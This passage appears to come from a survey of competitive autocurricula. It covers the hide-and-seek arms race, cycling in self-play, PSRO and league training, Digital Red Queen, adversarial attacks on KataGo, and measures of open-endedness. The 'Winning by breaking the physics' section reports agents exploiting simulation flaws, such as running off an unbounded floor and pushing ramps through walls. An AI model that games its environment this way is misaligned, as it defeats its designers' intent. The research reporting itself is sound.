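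Under the team reward, each hider's reward depends on whether its teammates are hidden too. If three hiders each stay out of sight 80 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all three are hidden at once only about 51 per cent of the time ($0.8^3$), and each earns an average of 0.02 per step. If each could stay hidden 95 per cent of the time, the average would be 0.71. A hider therefore gains a lot from a shelter that protects its teammates as well. Because teammates always receive the same reward, they have no conflict of interest like those in the orchard or over the lake, and only have to learn to coordinate.

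Baker and colleagues trained the agents by self-play with PPO, the same algorithm used to train the agents that never recovered from over-harvesting in one version of the commons game. All the agents shared one neural network, but each acted on its own observations and memory. Agents with separate networks also went through all six stages, but they needed more experience to do so.

### Six stages

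The table shows how each new strategy changed what the other team needed to learn. The timings are approximate numbers of episodes since the start of training.

| Stage | New behaviour | Episodes | Pressure on the other team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders flee and seekers pursue | From the start | Hiders need something to block the seekers' view |
| Fort building | Hiders shut themselves in with boxes and lock them | 25 million | Chasing no longer works |
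| Ramp use | Seekers push a ramp to the fort and climb in | 100 million | A fort is unsafe while a ramp is loose |
| Ramp defence | Hiders drag the ramps away and lock them | 110 million | Seekers need another way over the walls |
| Box surfing | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the fort | 380 million | Any loose box is a threat |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock every box before building their fort | Later | No counter-strategy appeared |

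At first, a seeker has no use for a ramp because it can see a hider in the open just as well from the floor. Once the hiders build forts, the seeker needs the ramp to get in. The ramp and the rules haven't changed, but the hiders' learning has changed which seeker policies work best. Leibo and colleagues call this kind of change a challenge.

The time between stages varied widely. The seekers took 75 million episodes to learn to overcome forts, while the hiders took 10 million to learn to counter ramps. The hiders were probably faster partly because they already knew how to drag and lock objects and only had to apply this to ramps. A seeker had to bring a ramp to the right wall, at the right angle, and then climb it, and it gained little from doing only part of this. Box surfing, which requires an even longer series of moves, took another 270 million episodes.

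The later strategies mostly built on earlier ones. Hiders that locked the ramps still built forts, and seekers had to climb a ramp before they could surf on boxes. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues found compounding innovation lacking in multi-agent algorithms. Hide-and-seek came closer to it than the commons game did, where agents learned to harvest and then to shoot. It also differed from rock-paper-scissors, where agents keep relearning the same strategies.

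Rewards alone would not have revealed the progress, because one team's gain is the other's loss and a team's average reward can stay the same whether both teams are improving or neither is. Baker and colleagues tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked. OpenAI acknowledges in its own summary of the project, *emergent tool use*, that these measures had limits too, because the distance an object has moved does not show where the agent took it, and someone has to think of a suitable measure for each new behaviour.

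The hiders also learned to divide up the work, often fetching separate boxes and bringing them to the same building site. With only 96 steps to prepare, a hider working alone might not have time to secure the ramps and close every gap. The designers never rewarded this cooperation directly. It developed because a better fort raised the whole team's reward.

### What the race depended on

To progress through these stages, the agents needed both competition and a great deal of experience in each update to the network. OpenAI measured this experience as the batch size, which counts short stretches of play. With batches of 8,000 or 16,000, the agents never reached ramp defence in the episodes allowed. They did with batches of 32,000 or more, and still larger batches saved time without greatly reducing the number of episodes needed. A small batch may contain too few examples of a rare success,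 such as a seeker's first climb into a fort, for the network to learn from.

The agents' training also depended on a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. Training compares the actual result with this estimate to determine whether an action went better than expected. During training, the critic received information about the whole world, including agents and objects hidden from the player it was assessing. When Baker and colleagues limited it to what the player could see, progress stalled early with the same amount of computation. A hider behind a wall can't see whether a seeker is about to find it, so a critic with the same view can't estimate how good the hiding spot is.

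In the full game, the room layout and the number of agents and objects change between episodes. When the researchers removed the walls and most of this variety, the six stages shrank to two. The arms race therefore also depended on the range of possibilities the designers had built into the world, much as Suarez and colleagues concluded when they called competition a curriculum magnifier.

The first four stages have been easier to reproduce than the recovery in the commons game. *SRL* (2023) describes an independent training system that ran the game with the original settings and reached ramp defence up to five times faster. On a map twice the size, this took almost twice as long with the same computing resources. Neither this study nor the next describes box surfing.

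*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) used a simpler version with one room, one seeker, two hiders, a box and a ramp. The method restarted many games from situations where the agents' estimates of future reward were uncertain or changing quickly, rather than always starting from a random arrangement. Many games began with the hiders already inside the room while they were learning to build forts, and later with the seeker near a wall while it was learning to use the ramp. The agents went through all four stages with half the experience that ordinary self-play needed.

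This result suggests that much of the original training time was spent waiting for agents to reach the right situation by chance. The arms race made it worthwhile for seekers to climb into forts, but they still had to discover how. They received no bonus for exploring, so the result is stronger evidence for exploration by exploitation than the commons game is. But PPO agents still choose their actions partly at random, and the first successful climbs probably happened by chance.

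### Winning by breaking the physics

The agents sometimes found strategies the designers did not want. In early versions, the floor had no edge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, describes how the hiders picked up a wall during their head start and ran backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers, so they always won. The researchers closed off the playing area and added a penalty for straying too far outside it.

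In Dawkins and Krebs's terms, the hiders had reached an optimum that kept the seekers from reaching theirs, so the race ended soon after it began. It reached six stages only because the designers changed the environment. An autocurriculum spares designers from choosing each task, but here they still had to notice when the sequence had stalled and fix it.

Box surfing also relies on a quirk of the simulation. An agent can push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground, so if it moves while holding the box beneath it, the box moves too. Some hiders found another flaw and got rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner at an angle that sent the ramps through the outer wall.

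How impressive the six stages are depends on what counts as a skill. Box surfing was a real discovery within the game, and OpenAI says its researchers did not know the environment supported some of the strategies. But box surfing would be useless on a real floor, and the final stage is only a defence against it. If only strategies that make physical sense count, the last stage is ramp defence, which is also where the later reproductions stopped.

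Baker and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. They acknowledge that this game allows a limited range of strategies and probably would not produce stages beyond the six without changes. They also consider the amount of experience the agents needed a serious weakness. At 240 steps per episode, 380 million episodes come to about 91 billion steps. They suggest that learning was slow because agents are rewarded for seeing or staying unseen, which is only indirectly related to behaviour such as moving a ramp.

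### Competition or curiosity?

To test whether curious agents would have discovered the same tools without opponents, the researchers trained other agents in the same kind of world using count-based exploration, which gives a bonus for reaching rarely visited states. In a common version, the bonus is $1/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$th visit to a state, so it falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth.

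The behavior of agents rewarded for reaching new states depended on what counted as a state. When only the positions of the boxes counted, the agents had a direct incentive to move boxes to new places, and they did. Meaningful interactions with objects became rarer as the researchers included more of the world in the state, because almost any movement then produced a new state and an agent could earn a bonus without touching a box. These agents moved things around with no apparent purpose, whereas the hide-and-seek agents built shelters. OpenAI concluded that competition should become the better way to teach skills relevant to people as environments grow more complex.

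A reward for curiosity can keep an agent from exploring further. Dharna and colleagues describe a programmer who rewarded an agent playing the video game *Pokémon Red* for reaching screens unlike any it had seen before. The agent left the first room quickly but then stayed in the starting town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing new images. Raising the threshold for what counted as new solved the problem.

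That simple repair is also a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's conclusion, because a better definition of novelty might have helped the curious agents too. The comparison depends partly on the researchers' judgement of which behaviour looked purposeful, and a game about hiding naturally rewards building shelters. The hide-and-seek agents often did better than the curious ones on five transfer tests, but not by much.

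### Fighting over food

Baker and colleagues also tried versions of the game with food, which gave the teams a resource to fight over. The hiders now had this to guard as well as their hiding place, and what they built depended on where the food could appear.

When the food stayed in one place, the hiders built their fort around it. When it moved, they made the fort larger to cover the places where it might appear. If that area was too large to enclose, they ignored the food and went back to protecting themselves. In another version, the hiders learned to trap the seekers instead, so they could leave the food unguarded.

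These forts resemble the territories in the orchard of Perolat and colleagues, where an agent gained a lasting advantage if a rich region had a single entrance. The orchard's designers had put up its walls, whereas the hiders built their own, so whether they could keep others away from the food depended partly on skills they had learned in the arms race. Trapping the seekers has the same effect as the time-out beam.

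The variants also show that agents do not always compete for a valuable resource. If guarding it takes too much work, they may do better to give it up. The reported strategies are all about who can reach the food, so they extend the orchard's lesson about territory but add little about how to make a limited supply last.

### Arms races after hide-and-seek

Most recent work with robots teaches basic movement first and uses competition to develop tactics. In *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams*, Su, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained four-legged robots to walk, dribble and kick, using rewards designed for each skill. A second network then learned when to use each skill. Attackers and defenders trained in turn, each against a collection of the other side's earlier policies. A side kept training until its win rate, counting a draw as half a win, reached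 a set level, which was 0.8 in one-against-one games.

The tactics became more elaborate as the two sides alternated. In one-against-one play, attackers began with simple shots and within three rounds of training learned to bounce the ball off a wall into the goal. Defenders learned to move early and intercept the rebound. With two attackers, one learned to wait and draw the defender closer before passing. Much later, one attacker blocked the defender's path so its teammate could get behind and play the ball forward. Once the attackers learned this, the defender could hardly reach the ball.

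The researchers ran policies from the simulation on real robots without further training, and the robots passed, scored and intercepted on a ten-by-eight-metre field. This is better evidence of physically useful behaviour than box surfing. The robots did not learn to move through the arms race, however. A single network that learned everything at once won 37.5 per cent of games against a fixed opponent, compared with 98.3 per cent for the two-level system. *RoboStriker* (2026) uses a similar division for humanoid boxing, where fighters learn strategy after they have mastered the movements. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* instead uses self-play to discover the basic movements themselves.

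In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a pursuer drone and an evader drone trained against each other and went through several periods of adaptation and counter-adaptation before their returns levelled off. The researchers take this levelling off as a sign that the pair was approaching a Nash equilibrium. According to *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents that train against a plain mix of past opponents waste time on ones that are too weak or too strong to teach them much. One remedy is to choose past opponents by performance, favouring the more challenging ones.

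Both sides must also keep learning. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) pits an attacker against a team of defenders. When the defenders learned to spread out, the attacker switched to attacks in tandem, and the defenders had to learn to focus their efforts. When the researchers stopped one side from adapting, the other soon stopped developing new strategies.

An arms race may not start even when both sides adapt. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) evolved two armies, red and blue. In one run, the share of successful red strategies that used a command to attack the weakest archer rose from 0 to 40 per cent over 16 generations. Over almost the same period, the share of blue strategies that used a command to heal archers rose from 1 to 30 per cent. Neither command became common in the other two runs. All three runs used the same rules, so whether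 the race began seems to have depended on chance.

*AgentGarten* (2026) returned to hide-and-seek with agents that already knew about objects and tools. One hider and one seeker, both run by a pretrained AI model, saw the world through generated video and acted by writing short programs. After each round of five games, they reviewed what had gone wrong and added written lessons to a playbook for the next round. Hiders were building shelters by round 4, and seekers were using ramps by round 10, after at most 50 games.

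The agents of 2019 needed about 100 million episodes to get that far, but *AgentGarten* warns against comparing the figures directly. The earlier agents started with random networks and had to discover what a ramp was for, while the new ones already had the idea and mainly had to learn how to carry it out. For example, one seeker fell short on its first leap from a ramp, moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again. The web text used to train the model may even have included descriptions of the original experiment. The study reports only these two milestones and no defence against ramps, so it is stronger evidence that agents can learn to use tools quickly than that their opponents' progress drove them to.

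## When does competition go in circles, and what prevents it?

An arms race can keep both sides learning without making either of them stronger. In rock-paper-scissors, players who keep countering their latest opponent eventually return to the strategy they started with. But in hide-and-seek, later strategies mostly built on earlier ones. Most competitive games have both some strategies that are simply better than others and some that beat one another in a loop. Training against many different opponents can keep agents from going in circles, but it takes a lot of computing. Even superhuman programs trained by self-play have had weaknesses that a much weaker player could exploit.

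### Chasing the latest opponent

Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by training only against its latest version. If version 1 plays rock, version 2 learns paper, version 3 learns scissors and version 4 goes back to rock. Each version wins every game against the one before, so a chart of these results would show only wins, even though version 301 plays exactly like version 1. Strategies like these are non-transitive because scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, but scissors loses to rock.

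DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an article about its StarCraft II program, describes the same problem in a much larger game. Army types counter one another much as rock, paper and scissors do. An agent concentrates on the strategies that are easier to improve and neglects the rest. It may then forget how to beat an opponent it used to defeat, so that opponent's old strategy starts working again.

Forgetting a strategy does harm when new versions of an agent start losing to old ones, but it is not always a sign of a cycle. Leibo and colleagues point out that the Go program AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several joseki, human experts' standard sequences, and later replaced some of them with new variations.

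### Separating skill from cycles

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, show how to split a game into a part that skill ratings explain and a part that is purely cyclic. The method covers games in which two players have the same options and one player's gain is the other's loss. Let $\phi(i,j)$ be the average margin by which strategy $i$ beats strategy $j$, with a negative number for a defeat. If there are $n$ strategies and all count equally, then

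$$f_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \phi(i,j), \qquad \phi(i,j) = (f_i - f_j) + c(i,j)$$

The rating $f_i$ is strategy $i$'s average margin against all $n$ strategies, including a draw with itself. The cyclic part, $c(i,j)$, is what remains of the result between $i$ and $j$ after subtracting the difference in their ratings, $f_i - f_j$.

In an invented game, A beats B by 4 points, B beats C by 4, and C beats A by 1. A's rating is (0 + 4 − 1)/3 = 1. In the same way, B's is 0 and C's is −1.

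| Match | Margin | Explained by ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| B against C | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C against A | 1 | −2 | 3 |

Based on the ratings alone, C would lose to A by 2, but the cyclic part adds 3, so C wins by 1. The last column is a game of rock-paper-scissors in which every win is worth 3 points.

If a game had only the rating part, beating the latest opponent would always be progress, because a new version that beat the old one would have a higher rating and would therefore do better than the old one against everyone else too. In the cyclic part, each strategy's results add up to zero, so whatever a new version gains against one opponent, it loses against others.

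Whether self-play goes in circles therefore depends on the relative size of the two parts. In the invented game, an agent that always picks whatever beats its latest opponent goes from A to C to B and back to A. If the cyclic part were 1 instead of 3, A would beat C by 1 and B by 2, so self-play would reach A and stay there.

The split can misrank players even when there are no loops. Suppose X beats Y and Z by 3 points each, and Y beats Z by 12. X beats everyone, but the average margins are 2 for X and 3 for Y, so the formula rates Y higher. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, show that the Elo ratings used in chess can make the same mistake. A large cyclic part therefore indicates that ratings explain the results badly, but researchers still have to check for actual loops.

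### Why real games resemble spinning tops

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents strength, and width represents how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in loops. The shape is narrow at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything, and wide in the middle, where many styles of play counter one another. It narrows again among the strongest players, whose results depend more on skill than on style.

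They also prove that some games contain very long loops. The proof uses strategies in which each player encodes a number in its opening moves, then looks up both players' numbers in a shared table and deliberately wins or loses according to the entry. If each player can send $n$ bits of information while both can still win or lose, there can be $2^n$ such strategies (rounded down), with any pattern of wins and losses among them, including a loop through all of them. Noughts and crosses allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a loop of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. No sensible player would use these strategies, so the theorem does not show that learning agents will get caught in such loops.

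For evidence about more ordinary play, Czarnecki and colleagues sampled strategies from nine games. For most games, they generated about 1,000 agents from search programs of varying strength, including some that tried to lose. They then found the mix of agents that no other agent could beat, set those agents aside and repeated the process with the rest. If a mix contains many agents, players at that level need many styles to avoid being exploited. All nine games had roughly the predicted shape.

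Records of human play show it too. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found it in games from two chess websites, both by grouping strategies in this way and by counting loops of three. *JiangJun* (2023) found it in more than 10,000 games of Chinese chess. Colonel Blotto is an exception. In this game, two players secretly divide a limited budget among several areas, and the higher bid wins each area. The number of strategies a player has to mix keeps growing with the level of play.

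The width of the top affects how many opponents an agent needs. In another experiment, Czarnecki and colleagues started with a population of weak strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest with one that beat the population on average. Small populations went in circles, but populations above a critical size reached the strongest strategies in almost all the real games. A single strategy was enough in a game whose results were fully explained by ratings, but no population size was enough in a purely cyclic game.

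A designer can't easily calculate the critical size in advance, because that would require searching the whole game. But an agent that starts with some skill, for example from imitating people, begins higher up the spinning top and should need fewer opponents.

### Training against past selves

The simplest remedy, fictitious self-play, trains each new version against an even mix of all earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first version plays rock, the second learns paper. The third also learns paper, because it beats rock and draws with paper. Scissors becomes worthwhile only after paper has built up in the pool. New versions still switch moves, but less and less often, and each move's share of the pool approaches a third.

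In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, this mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium if each new version is a best response to the pool. The newest agent has no such guarantee, and an opponent could still beat it. The method also spends much of its training on outdated opponents, and DeepMind found that it was not enough to produce strong StarCraft agents.

### Solving the game so far

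*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, choose the mix of opponents more carefully. In its standard form, the method repeats four steps:

1. Play every policy in the pool against every other and record the average results in a payoff table.
2. Solve the table for a Nash equilibrium, which gives the proportions in which to mix the policies.
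3. Train a new policy against opponents drawn from this mix.
4. Add it to the pool, and stop when training no longer finds a policy that beats the mix.

The opponents stay fixed during the third step, so the learner doesn't face a moving target.

In the invented game, a pool that starts with B first gains A, which beats B. The equilibrium between those two is to play only A, so the pool next gains C, which beats A. With all three strategies, the equilibrium plays A and C with probability 4/9 each and B with probability 1/9. No strategy beats this mix, so the process ends instead of looping. C has the lowest rating but gets as much weight as A, because no other strategy beats A.

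When the Nash equilibrium is the target, the process eventually reaches an equilibrium of the full game if there are finitely many strategies and training always has some chance of finding a better response when one exists. It may have to find every strategy first, as it did here. In their survey of the method, *Policy Space Response Oracles*, Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) cite a proof that the number of rounds can grow exponentially in some types of game.

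The payoff table also grows quickly with the number of players. With ten policies per player, two players need 100 entries and five players need 100,000. Every player needs a new policy in each round, and each new policy takes a full training run. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) lets all the players learn from the same recorded games, which greatly reduced the number of training games. Versions that combined this approach with the ordinary method were nearly as accurate as the ordinary method alone.

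The early equilibrium may also be a poor guide to the full game. If the pool has only two weak policies, a response to them may exploit a mistake that no good player would make. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every policy in the pool a minimum chance of being the opponent, even if the equilibrium left it out.

Balduzzi and colleagues tried to keep the pool varied by training each policy in the equilibrium mix only against those it beats or draws with. Training rock to do better against paper would make it more like scissors, and if every strategy were trained to fix its weaknesses, all three would become more alike. In a Blotto game with ten coins and three areas, their method outperformed both self-play and the standard method with the same number of training runs. However, it may fill the pool with specialists that each exploit one particular opponent.

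In a large game, nobody can check every possible response. When training fails to find a policy that beats the mix, Bighashdel and colleagues, following earlier work, call the result a "resource-bounded" equilibrium. A better search might still find a policy that beats it.

### A league with exploiters

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, assigned some agents to search for weaknesses full-time. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a league with three kinds of agent:

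| Agent | Opponents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Itself and all past players, especially those that often beat it | To become strong against everyone |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents | To find flaws in the main agents |
| League exploiter | All past players | To find flaws that the whole league shares |

The league regularly saved copies of its agents as new opponents. It also periodically reset the exploiters to an earlier policy learned from human games, so that they would look for new attacks. An exploiter doesn't have to be good at StarCraft in general, because even one attack that works creates an incentive for the main agents to learn a defence.

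In a simplified test with one map and one match-up, agents trained by plain self-play were almost as strong as those trained with the league's mix of self-play and past opponents, but more forgetful. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

AlphaStar's final agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of rated human players. Throughout training, the equilibrium among all the league's players gave most weight to recent ones, which suggests that the league wasn't going in circles. Unlike PSRO, though, the league hasn't been proven to reach an equilibrium. Vinyals and colleagues also note that their matches against anonymous human opponents did not measure how well AlphaStar would do against someone who could play it repeatedly and look for a weakness.

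The league trained twelve agents for 44 days, each on 32 specialised processors, and produced almost 900 players. It depends heavily on this scale. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a project that rebuilt the league with fewer resources, reports that a single training period for the exploiters took more than ten days, and that with less training they could hardly keep up with the main agent.

Much of the league's variety also came from human play. All the agents began by imitating human games, and training penalized them for straying too far from how humans play. DeepMind says the agents would have had almost no chance of finding successful strategies without this human knowledge. AlphaStar therefore shows that a league can preserve and refine a wide range of strategies, but it is weaker evidence that competition alone can create that range.

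### Digital Red Queen

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference old opponents make. They used Core War, a 1984 programming game in which short programs called warriors fight inside the memory of a simulated computer. The warriors take turns running one instruction each. A warrior can overwrite a rival's code with an instruction that stops the rival, and can also copy or rewrite its own code. At every step, the survivors split a fixed reward, so a warrior gains from lasting longer and from eliminating others.

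A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes the warriors and proposes changes to them, but it does not learn. A search program tests the changes and keeps the best warrior it has found for each style of play, defined by how many processes the warrior starts and how much memory it uses. At the end of a round, the best warrior becomes that round's champion. In the full version, warriors in the next round fight all the earlier champions at once.

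When warriors had only one fixed opponent, the search produced specialists. Kumar and colleagues ran it separately against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the resulting warriors beat or tied with 96.3 per cent of the human-written ones, but a single warrior beat or tied with only 27.9 per cent on average.

The researchers then ran 96 experiments with many rounds each. Training against up to ten earlier champions produced 77 per cent fewer rock-paper-scissors loops than training against only the latest one. The warriors also came to beat or tie with a larger share of human-written warriors that they had not met in training. One warrior highlighted in the paper beat or tied with about 85 per cent of them.

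The warriors also became more general when they trained against only the latest champion. A sequence of champions can therefore cycle and still improve, which is consistent with the split between ratings and cycles. Training against old opponents reduced the cycling but was not necessary for progress.

### Separate runs, similar behaviour

The 96 experiments began with different warriors, but their champions behaved more alike over time. Kumar and colleagues measured each warrior's behaviour by its scores against 317 human-written opponents. In later rounds, the warriors' scores varied less from one run to another, while their code remained as varied as before. The researchers compare this to insects and mammals evolving eyes independently.

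The trend toward convergence was weak and showed up only in statistics across many runs. Complete convergence would take an exponentially growing number of rounds. Warriors with similar scores may also beat the same opponents using different tactics.

Even so, the result gives some reason to doubt that autocurricula will keep producing variety. If separate runs drift toward the same all-round behaviour, starting more of them will add fewer new challenges than one would expect from the number of runs. We would expect this drift from the shape that Czarnecki and colleagues describe, in which fewer styles remain viable as players get stronger.

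Making warriors face several earlier champions to prevent loops may also reduce how much each new champion challenges them. A new champion changes the whole task for a warrior that faces only one, but is just a tenth of the opposition for a warrior that faces ten. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains why behaviour changed less and less within each run, although they did not expect separate runs to converge.

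Variety still helped the search, even though the champions ended up behaving alike. When the researchers kept only the best warrior instead of one for each style, the search produced weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

### Gaps in superhuman Go programs

Such problems occur even in Go, where programs trained by self-play have far surpassed the best human players. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary solely to beat one fixed opponent, the Go program KataGo. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. In its main attack, it gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones.

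The adversary beats KataGo but is a poor Go player that human amateurs can beat. KataGo easily beats those amateurs, so the three form a loop like rock, paper and scissors. Human experts also learned to use the attack without a computer's help, and it worked against other strong Go programs.

Self-play had left this gap because KataGo usually played against versions of itself, which did not tend to build such positions. A win rate against past versions could not have revealed the gap. The adversary was in effect a main exploiter like those in the AlphaStar league, except that KataGo was not trained on the games it lost.

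Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against the attack: training on hand-built positions that resemble it, alternating rounds of training for attacker and defender, and using a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring.

KataGo's defeats contradict the simplest form of the spinning top, in which every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy below. They are consistent with the form that Czarnecki and colleagues apply to real games, which requires only that a group of stronger strategies, mixed in the right proportions, does at least as well as a weaker group. Under this form, an individual program near the top can still lose to an odd strategy from much lower down.

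### Can cultural memory break the cycle?

Leibo and colleagues suggest that humans escaped such loops because they have an unusually long cultural memory. Other animals face autocurricula too, but people can pass on an innovation after the challenge that prompted it has gone, so the next generation can build on it instead of rediscovering it.

In a proposed process called the cumulative-culture loop, a growing population means more people compete for the same resources, which pushes them to innovate. Others copy innovations that help people survive, so the population grows again. A larger population is also less likely to lose a skill by accident, such as when the only master of a craft dies. The loop can continue until the environment can't support more people and no further innovation raises that limit.

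A pool of past opponents provides a partial memory, which the Malthusian training method lacked. In that method, a species could lose an old skill when its network learned a new one. The pool preserves old challenges, which makes agents less likely to forget how to meet them, but the agents cannot consult an earlier version or copy a skill from it.

Memory can prevent relearning, but the game has to offer something further to learn. Someone who remembers every game of rock-paper-scissors ever played still can't do better against a perfect opponent than by choosing at random. Memory helps most when old skills can combine into new ones, as they did when the hiders locked both boxes and ramps.

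Cook and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning agents could build on what earlier generations had learned. New agents could observe a member of the previous generation but also had to learn on their own. When training balanced observation with independent learning, later generations improved on earlier ones and outperformed agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. The tasks involved remembering sequences, visiting goals in the right order and planning short routes. None of the tasks involved competition between agents, so the experiment supports the claim that skills can accumulate across generations but does not test whether accumulation breaks a strategic cycle.

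## Does complexity keep growing in larger worlds and populations?

Agents that avoid cycling through the same strategies can still run out of new things to learn. In hide-and-seek, for example, agents stopped developing new strategies after six stages, and after fewer in a simpler world. Other researchers have tried much larger worlds with far more agents. In one of the largest experiments, Bejjani and colleagues let populations of over 60,000 simulated creatures evolve without any reward. Populations in larger worlds were much more likely to evolve a way to use food left on land by their own dead, but few further innovations followed. In older simulations, complexity usually levelled off, although whether it did depends on what the researchers measured.

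### What counts as more complex?

The simplest measure of complexity is a count of distinct strategies, though people can disagree about how to count cases like box surfing. More generally, *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated ecologies of language models, points out that most definitions of open-endedness require researchers to choose in advance what to look at, even though an open-ended system may produce kinds of novelty that nobody expected.

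Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, proposed statistics that don't require anyone to interpret behaviour. They track components, which can be genotypes in a simulation or families of species in the fossil record, and record how long each one lasts. If $a_i$ is the current age of component $i$ and $D$ is the number of components present, then

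$$A_{\text{total}} = \sum_i a_i, \qquad A_{\text{mean}} = \frac{A_{\text{total}}}{D}$$

If three genotypes have lasted 10, 4 and 1 steps, the total activity is 15 and the mean is 5. Another statistic, new activity, covers only components that have just lasted long enough to suggest they are useful.

Bedau and colleagues estimate how long a genotype would last by chance by running a "neutral shadow" alongside the simulation. Births and deaths happen at the same times in both, but the shadow picks at random which individuals reproduce and which die. A genotype that lasts longer than the shadow would predict has probably survived because it is well adapted.

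These statistics sort evolving systems into three classes. Systems in the first class show no adaptation. In the second, new adaptations keep appearing but diversity stays within limits. In the third, diversity also grows without limit. Bedau and colleagues placed the fossil record in the third class, but not Echo, John Holland's simulation in which agents fight, trade and mate.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, start instead from an observer who tries to predict what a system will produce next. The products could be an agent's successive policies, for example. Let $\ell(t, T)$ be the observer's error in predicting product $T$ after seeing everything up to time $t$. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

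$$\text{Novelty:}\quad \forall t,\ \forall T > t,\ \exists T' > T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)]$$

$$\text{Learnability:}\quad \forall T,\ \forall t < t' < T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t', T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)]$$

Novelty means that the system will always go on to produce something harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more of the system's history makes any given product easier to predict. A television showing random noise is not open-ended, because once the observer knows the statistics of the noise, nothing harder to predict appears. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels surprises the observer every time, but the earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

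A system can also stop being open-ended after a while. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training because of limits in both the tasks and the agent's neural network.

Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, set a stricter standard, which a growing list of behaviours alone would not meet. They define open-endedness by a small set of reusable operations, such as comparing or retrieving, and rules for combining them into an unlimited range of solutions. They argue that agents trained with autocurricula may replay a whole skill in a similar situation but rarely break it into parts they could use elsewhere.

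### A toy model that passes the test

These measures can disagree. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley set out to build the simplest models that would pass the test of Bedau and colleagues. In one model, each square of a grid holds a host with a fixed 32-bit string, and parasites evolve to match the strings. A mutant parasite can replace a neighbour if it matches the host at least as well, and parasites occasionally spread to hosts without any.

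Diversity kept growing until Maley stopped the runs with half the grid full. Maley classified the model's evolutionary activity as unbounded, but this assumed that new activity, which was rising, would eventually overtake that of the neutral shadow. Maley also writes that "no one would be satisfied" with the model as an open-ended system, because its products would never surprise anyone. The model would probably also fail Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, because an observer who knows the hosts' strings and has seen that parasites come to match them has little left to learn.

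Maley concludes that the test was incomplete because the designer supplied the model's niches, whereas in an open-ended system they should arise from the organisms themselves. Leibo and colleagues make much the same point about evolution in nature.

### Where earlier ecologies levelled off

Researchers have been building simulated ecologies since the early 1990s. In one of them, Tierra, the organisms are computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. Maley reports that after the first parasites appeared, most innovations drove existing species to extinction instead of opening up unused resources. New species kept replacing old ones, but diversity did not really expand.

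Avida, a later system, also evolves self-copying programs. According to Yaeger (2009), in *How evolution guides complexity*, programs in a single fixed niche always became more complex, as measured by how much information their genomes held about the environment. Yaeger considers this a better measure of adaptation than of complexity, because it leaves out other species and new niches.

Yaeger's simulation, Polyworld, held between 90 and 300 agents that could eat, mate and attack one another. The measure of complexity was highest when the parts of an agent's neural network both specialised and worked together. Yaeger ran ten simulations with natural selection and paired each with a second one that had births and deaths at the same times as the first, but chose at random which agents reproduced and died.

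Complexity at first rose faster under selection than in the random runs, while the agents were adapting to find food and mates. It then levelled off at what Yaeger calls a "good enough" solution, although in several runs it later rose to a second plateau. The random runs caught up by about step 7,000 of 30,000 and then scored higher on average. A high score did not mean that an agent could do anything useful. When Yaeger bred agents directly for complexity, their score reached about 0.9, compared with 0.25 to 0.35 in the other runs, but they did not look for food, and many turned in tight circles.

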